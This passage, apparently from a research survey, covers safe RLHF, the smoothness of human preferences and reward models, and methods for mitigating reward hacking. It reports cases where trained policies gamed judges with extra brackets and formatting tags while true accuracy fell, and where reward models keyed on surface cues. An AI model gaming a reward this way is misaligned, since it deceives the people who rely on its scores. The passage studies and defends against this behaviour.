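The dead zone brought the cost below the limit in all three tasks, but returns were 3% to 22% lower than with the Bradley–Terry version. Li and colleagues prove only that the dead zone makes the upper tail heavier, not that the tail has the right size. In their tests, δ = 0.1 was too small and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious. They adjust δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labels, but this share measures only how often violations happen, not how bad they are. They also assume that people's feedback contains no errors.

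Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. They compare the new policy's costs with a reference policy's at every quantile, such as the median and the 99th percentile, and require the new policy to improve on the reference by a minimum total amount. In their experiments, this made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on a separate set of harmful prompts, while helpfulness remained competitive.

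However, their total counts only the quantiles where the new policy is better. Suppose the reference always has cost 1, and the new policy has cost 0 in 99% of cases and 50 in the other 1%. The total improvement is 0.99, although its worst cases are much worse. Chittepu and colleagues also allow more weight on the high quantiles. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the improvement in this example would be zero, and the new policy would fail.

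### What the separate questions require

To collect separate labels for safety, someone has to know in advance which jump to ask about. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that methods like Safe RLHF need separate labels for the task and for safety, whereas real preferences often mix several unknown goals. If people only say which delivery they prefer, the learner can't tell whether they rejected a motion because it was slow or because it spilled the cup.

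Comparisons may also be the wrong format for judging whether a response is safe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that a Bradley–Terry cost model has to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. In one of its examples, the cost model from Safe RLHF classified a safe response as unsafe, with a score of 0.80. The paper instead trains a language model on labelled examples to classify responses directly, and this model gave the same response a score of 0.05.

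Outside language models, researchers have also combined comparisons with separate constraints. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search for the design people like best among those that satisfy given constraints, and tried it with professional designers. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) models utility with a Gaussian process trained on pairwise comparisons and adds feedback about crashes. This suits robots well because a crash is usually easy to recognise, even when people can't say exactly how good a motion was.

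Ruling out rare failures takes many tests, even with perfect labels. A robot that fails once in 1,000 deliveries has a 5% chance of completing about 3,000 in a row without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, and the robot would need new tests whenever its policy changed substantially.

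## Measuring smoothness in people and in reward models

Checking whether people's preferences are Lipschitz takes many observations, because each comparison gives only one random answer. Reward models are easier to check, since a computer can score as many variations of a text or a motion as researchers like. But a reward model can be steep where people's preferences are smooth, or the reverse.

### What a test on people would take

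If comparisons of a pair at distance d split 95 to 5, the near-tie inequality implies that L is at least 0.45/d. More comparisons can raise this lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound, because the preference function may be steeper somewhere between the tested pairs.

Measuring even one win rate takes many answers. Suppose clip A beats a third clip 50% of the time, and a similar clip B beats it 60% of the time. With n answers per pair, the difference between these rates has a standard error of √(0.49/n), so it takes about 200 answers per pair for the 10-point difference to reach two standard errors. Comparing A with B directly takes fewer answers, because equally good clips should split the votes evenly. With 100 answers, a 60% win rate is two standard errors above 50%.

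Most datasets have one or a few answers per pair. HelpSteer3-Preference kept three. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot's reward model on 350 human comparisons, which is too few to give even two pairs 200 answers each.

Small samples also exaggerate L. If 1,000 pairs are all exact ties and 20 people judge each, two or three pairs will split 17 to 3 or worse by chance. Estimating L from the most extreme pair would then give 0.35/d or higher, although the true value could be zero. Researchers therefore need to retest extreme pairs with new judgments.

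A better design is to pick one suspected threshold and bring the two options closer together step by step. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a person accepts a robot passing at 30 cm or more but misjudges distances by about 2 cm. Each pair of passes is centred on 30 cm. The last column assumes the person perceives distance perfectly and always picks the acceptable pass.

| Gap between passes | Win rate of the farther pass | Lower bound on L, per metre | Answers for two standard errors | Lower bound on L without noise |
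|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 69% | 9.6 | 27 | 25 |
| 1 cm | 60% | 9.9 | about 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 cm | 55% | 9.9 | about 400 | 100 |

With noise, the bound levels off near the true constant of 10, whereas with a true jump it doubles whenever the gap halves. Ten answers are enough to tell a 95% win rate from a coin flip at any distance, so the hard part of detecting a jump is knowing where to look.

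### Different scores for similar clips

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reports a pattern that looks like evidence against smooth judgements. It uses recordings from an earlier study in which 50 people watched software agents learn to bowl, find treasure and play hide-and-seek. As they watched, each person gave a continuously varying score between −1 and 1, for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes in each other task. Each data point combines a score with a clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions.

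Ji and Chen converted the clips into vectors with a pretrained image network. They then plotted each person's clips in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items together. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, although this was less clear in bowling.

If jumps in people's values caused such differences, they would tend to divide the map into regions of high and low scores, but Ji and Chen found no clear relation between a clip's position and its score. The map is weak evidence either way, because t-SNE distorts distances and the image network may miss the detail that mattered to the viewer, such as a glimpse of the treasure.

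Ji and Chen attribute the pattern mainly to drift. People may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. Fatigue, lapses of attention and slow reactions add noise. The clips are half a second apart, so a viewer who responds half a second late scores the wrong one.

Their method compares only clips from the same five seconds. Each five-second window has ten clips, which make 45 pairs, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these pairs produced better policies than models trained on the raw scores. Pooling the evaluators' models made the method work across a wider range of people. These results are consistent with drift, but ignoring small differences and pooling people also reduce noise, so we can't tell from them whether drift or noise was the larger problem.

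Drift matters less when people compare two clips side by side. Suppose a viewer's score is the clip's quality minus the standard they currently expect. A clip of quality 0.4 gets 0.3 when the standard is 0.1, and −0.2 when the standard has risen to 0.6. If the viewer saw two clips of quality 0.4 together, the same standard would apply to both and the clips would tie. Ji and Chen's finding is therefore a reason for caution about scores collected over time, but only weak evidence against a Lipschitz preference function.

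Replaying clips could separate the three explanations. If a person scores the same clip differently a few seconds apart, the cause is noise. If the scores agree after a few seconds but not after several minutes, the cause is drift. If identical clips always get the same score but a slightly altered clip gets a very different one, the person's judgement has a jump or a very steep slope.

### Reward models that change when the meaning doesn't

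Researchers can change a reward model's input in a way that shouldn't matter to people and see how far the score moves. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses of an existing benchmark. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, or target particular subjects, such as mathematics.

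Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, mostly by checking whether each still ranked the better response first. The benchmark's mathematics problems always put the right answer in a box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned to recognise the box. Of the seven classifiers, which output a score directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes left the rankings mostly intact but moved the scores a lot.

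Not all the changes are neutral. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one, which might also mislead a person in a hurry. The paraphrases are a fairer test of smoothness, and they usually reduce accuracy less.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, judge a robot's progress on a task consistently when the instruction is reworded but the recording stays the same. The benchmark has 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Rewording the instruction was sometimes enough to change a model's verdict from failure to success. This inconsistency was widespread, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models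 trained specifically on robot trajectories were much more stable.

Here the distance between the two trajectories is zero, so no metric on trajectories can explain the change in score. A Lipschitz condition would have to include the instruction and treat its paraphrases as close. *GridWM-Judge* reports similar instability in simple grid worlds, where verdicts depended on the wording, the order of the evidence and how the images were drawn.

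Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested text reward models on reworded prompts. Each prompt describes a preference that fits one of four responses, and each preference has three equivalent phrasings. A model is consistent on an item if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings. Among 24 reward models, those that output a single score tended to combine accuracy and consistency better than those that generate a written judgement. The best model picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

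*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test for such effects. For each pair of responses, the test computes the model's predicted probability that the better one wins, before and after a change. It divides the average fall in this probability by the standard deviation of the falls, and rejects the model if this ratio exceeds a chosen margin and the fall is statistically significant.

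This test can miss rare jumps because it averages over pairs, while a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 for 1% of pairs and stays the same for the rest, the average fall is 0.009 and the ratio is only 0.1.

### Reward models that miss small errors

The opposite failure is a score that barely moves when a small change makes a response wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that the correct answer beats the short wrong one 50.2% of the time and loses to the long wrong one 54.5% of the time.

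The benchmark contains 1,327 prompts on general chat, mathematics, programming and safety. For most of them, the same language model wrote both the right and the wrong response, so the quality of the writing is a weak clue to which one is right. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong response has the more attractive style. The best model of 2024 averaged 70.1% accuracy overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing.

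Newer models do much better, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows by reproducing scores for V2, a later series from the same developer:

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| V2 based on Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| V2 based on Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

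*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) lists a still better model in this series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 92.8%. The paper's own system, which lets a language model consult checklists and run tools before judging, scored 91.5%, and the same language model without these aids scored 89.8%. Reward models therefore do not inherently miss small errors.

A high score on one benchmark still doesn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere. When ranking responses by how well they followed instructions, the model that scored 92.8% had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The system from *Skill-RM* reached 0.52. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports another kind of insensitivity. Removing the problem statement hardly changed the scores of solutions, although judging a solution properly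 requires knowing the problem.

A reward model's scores can thus differ sharply between responses that people would find about equally good, or barely differ when people would strongly prefer one. This comparison with people is partly an assumption, because these benchmarks don't measure how often people choose each response. Their designers assume that a paraphrase is about as appealing as the original and that a factual error makes a response worse. Someone who knows no physics might score the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat alike, so ordinary raters could be nearly indifferent between responses that an expert would rate very differently.

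### Steep pairs as a sign of error

Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained to increase a learned reward produces responses that the reward model overrates. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use the Lipschitz condition to identify such errors. They assume the true reward has Lipschitz constant L in the response. If the learned rewards of two similar responses differ by more than L times the distance between the responses, at least one of those rewards must be wrong.

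Call two responses to the same prompt a steep pair if they are at most δ apart and their learned rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. Let P(S) be the probability that two responses drawn from the current policy form a steep pair. The Bradley–Terry loss measures how badly a reward predicts people's choices, and the learned reward's loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

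2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(S)

The bound follows in three steps:

1. In a steep pair, the learned reward predicts that the response with the higher score wins with probability above σ(K). The true rewards differ by at most Lδ, so the true probability is at most σ(Lδ).
2. If the true probability is p and the prediction is q, the expected loss is higher than necessary by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality says that this is at least 2(p − q)².
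3. The learned reward can't do better than the true one on any other pair, so multiplying by P(S) gives a lower bound on the average.

For example, if K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P(S) = 0.1, then σ(K) is 0.881 and σ(Lδ) is 0.622. The bound is 2 × 0.258² × 0.1, or about 0.013. For comparison, predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69.

The bound can be far below the actual extra loss. In this example, the extra loss is at least 0.022 if we use the exact divergence instead of Pinsker's inequality. If K rises to 10, the bound only doubles to 0.028, while the exact minimum rises to 0.31.

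A reward model without steep pairs can also be badly wrong. A model that gives every response the same score has P(S) = 0, and the 0.01 difference in the Schrödinger example is far too small to count as steep. The bound therefore covers only errors where the reward model changes too fast.

The formula also works only if the true reward is Lipschitz. Suppose people value two similar responses 2 units apart because one is harmful. A reward model that reproduces this difference exactly has no extra loss, but if Lδ is wrongly assumed to be 0.5, the formula would still count the pair as an error.

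### From steep pairs to a training method

Ackermann and colleagues connect steep pairs to the shape of the maximum that training reaches. A maximum is flat if a small change in the policy's parameters barely lowers the average learned reward. They assume that the policy picks a central action and adds normally distributed noise Z, and that the learned reward is β-smooth. The slope of the learned reward at the central action is then at most

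G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β·E‖Z‖

Here L̂ is the largest fall in average reward when the parameters move by a set amount, D is how far that movement shifts the central action, and E‖Z‖ is the average size of the noise. A steep pair needs a slope above K/δ. If K/δ is larger than G, no steep pair can occur within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/β of the central action, so P(S) is at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r).

Suppose actions are single numbers, β is 1, D is 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and K/δ is 0.8. If L̂ is 0.05, then G is 0.43 and r is 0.37, and a steep pair has a probability of at most about 0.0004. If L̂ is 0.2, then r is 0.07 and the bound is 0.97, which is almost uninformative.

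The method favours flat maxima by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the reward. The gradient is zero at an exact maximum, however sharp the peak, so the penalty works by discouraging steep approaches during training. The method estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, taking a small step along it, and computing the gradient again. On the researchers' hardware, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

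The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. The table compares the two on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The first three columns show how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on general instructions. The last two show accuracy on school mathematics after training with a weak language model as the judge.

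| Training | Win rate, 0.5B | Win rate, 1.5B | Win rate, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Reward hacking was obvious in the mathematics task. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose while true accuracy fell, and the trained model produced extra brackets and formatting tags that inflated those scores. The gradient norm increased as the reward hacking began.

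A separate experiment on summarising posts tested the theory more directly, using a second reward model in place of people. In each training cycle, once the reward had levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the learned reward's Bradley–Terry loss fell together. This supports the link between flatness and accuracy, at least for that pair of reward models.

The theory doesn't strictly apply to any of these experiments. Language models choose among discrete texts, not from a normal distribution, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the language model's internal representation. They also acknowledge that on math problems, the true reward might be positive only for one correct answer in one format, which would violate continuity. The gradient penalty still helped when a fixed rule checked the answers,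 raising the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%. This is evidence that the method works, but not that people's preferences are Lipschitz. The penalty could also lead a policy to a maximum that is flat but wrong, although they didn't observe this.

### Other ways to make training robust

Wu and colleagues change how the reward model is trained, rather than the policy. They automatically paraphrase each response in the training data and add a penalty of ten times the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. This method needs pairs of texts that should count as equal, but no numerical distance between texts.

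| Benchmark section | Original, standard | Original, with penalty | Altered, standard | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Subtle chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered texts in three of the four sections, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. A language model judge also preferred answers selected with the new reward model in up to 59% of cases. But accuracy on the original texts fell in all four sections, and in the safety section it fell on the altered texts too. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety didn't benefit because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

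Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and ask how easily its verdict could flip. In their setting, the policy writes several responses to a prompt. A response's advantage A is its score minus the group's average, and training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward model computes scores by applying a final layer of weights to a list of features h. The smallest change in those weights that could flip the sign of A is

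Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. Their method multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is set from the typical values of Δ in the current batch. Suppose two responses both score 1 above average, but their features lie 2 and 10 units from the average. Then Δ is 0.5 and 0.1, and with ε = 0.05 their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If ε exceeds Δ, the weight becomes negative and the update reverses direction.

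In tests on summaries and general instructions, the method had a higher win rate than its competitors in most settings. It uses distances between the reward model's own features rather than a distance between texts chosen in advance. It treats steepness in almost the opposite way to Ackermann and colleagues. Δ is the change in reward per unit of feature distance, so the method treats a large score difference between responses with similar features as reliable, whereas it would be suspicious under a Lipschitz assumption.

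### Enforced smoothness and real thresholds

Whether these methods would erase a real threshold depends on what they smooth. The gradient penalty and the method of Ono and colleagues don't alter the reward model, so any threshold it has learned remains. The gradient penalty could still make a narrow but genuinely good region harder to reach, because the policy must climb a steep slope to get there.

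Nayak and colleagues penalize the reward model for large rewards at any time step and for fast changes from one step to the next. Both penalties are weak. If the reward drops by 5 at one of 50 transitions because the robot hits something, the average squared change is 0.5, and the weight of 0.001 reduces this to 0.0005. This is so small that the model can easily keep the drop if it helps to predict people's choices. A much larger weight would shrink the drop and spread it over neighbouring steps.

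Training on paraphrases erases a threshold in the reward model only when a paraphrase changes the meaning enough to cross it. For example, a faulty paraphrase of a safety warning might drop the word "not", and the penalty for scoring paraphrases differently would then pull the scores of safe and dangerous advice together. Wu and colleagues had no strict guarantee that their automatic paraphrases kept the meaning. The fall from 70.6% to 66.4% on subtle chat is concerning because those questions depend on small differences, although part of the standard model's higher score may have come from quirks of the benchmark.

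Directly limiting the reward model's Lipschitz constant would be riskier. Suppose people prefer a correct warning to its dangerous negation 95% of the time, a utility difference of 2.9 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the two sentences are 0.1 apart in the model's representation and the limit is 5, their scores can differ by at most 0.5. The model would then predict that people prefer the negation at least 38% of the time, instead of 5%. To allow the true difference at that distance, the limit would have to be at least 29, and the model could also give very different scores to two harmless paraphrases 0.1 apart.
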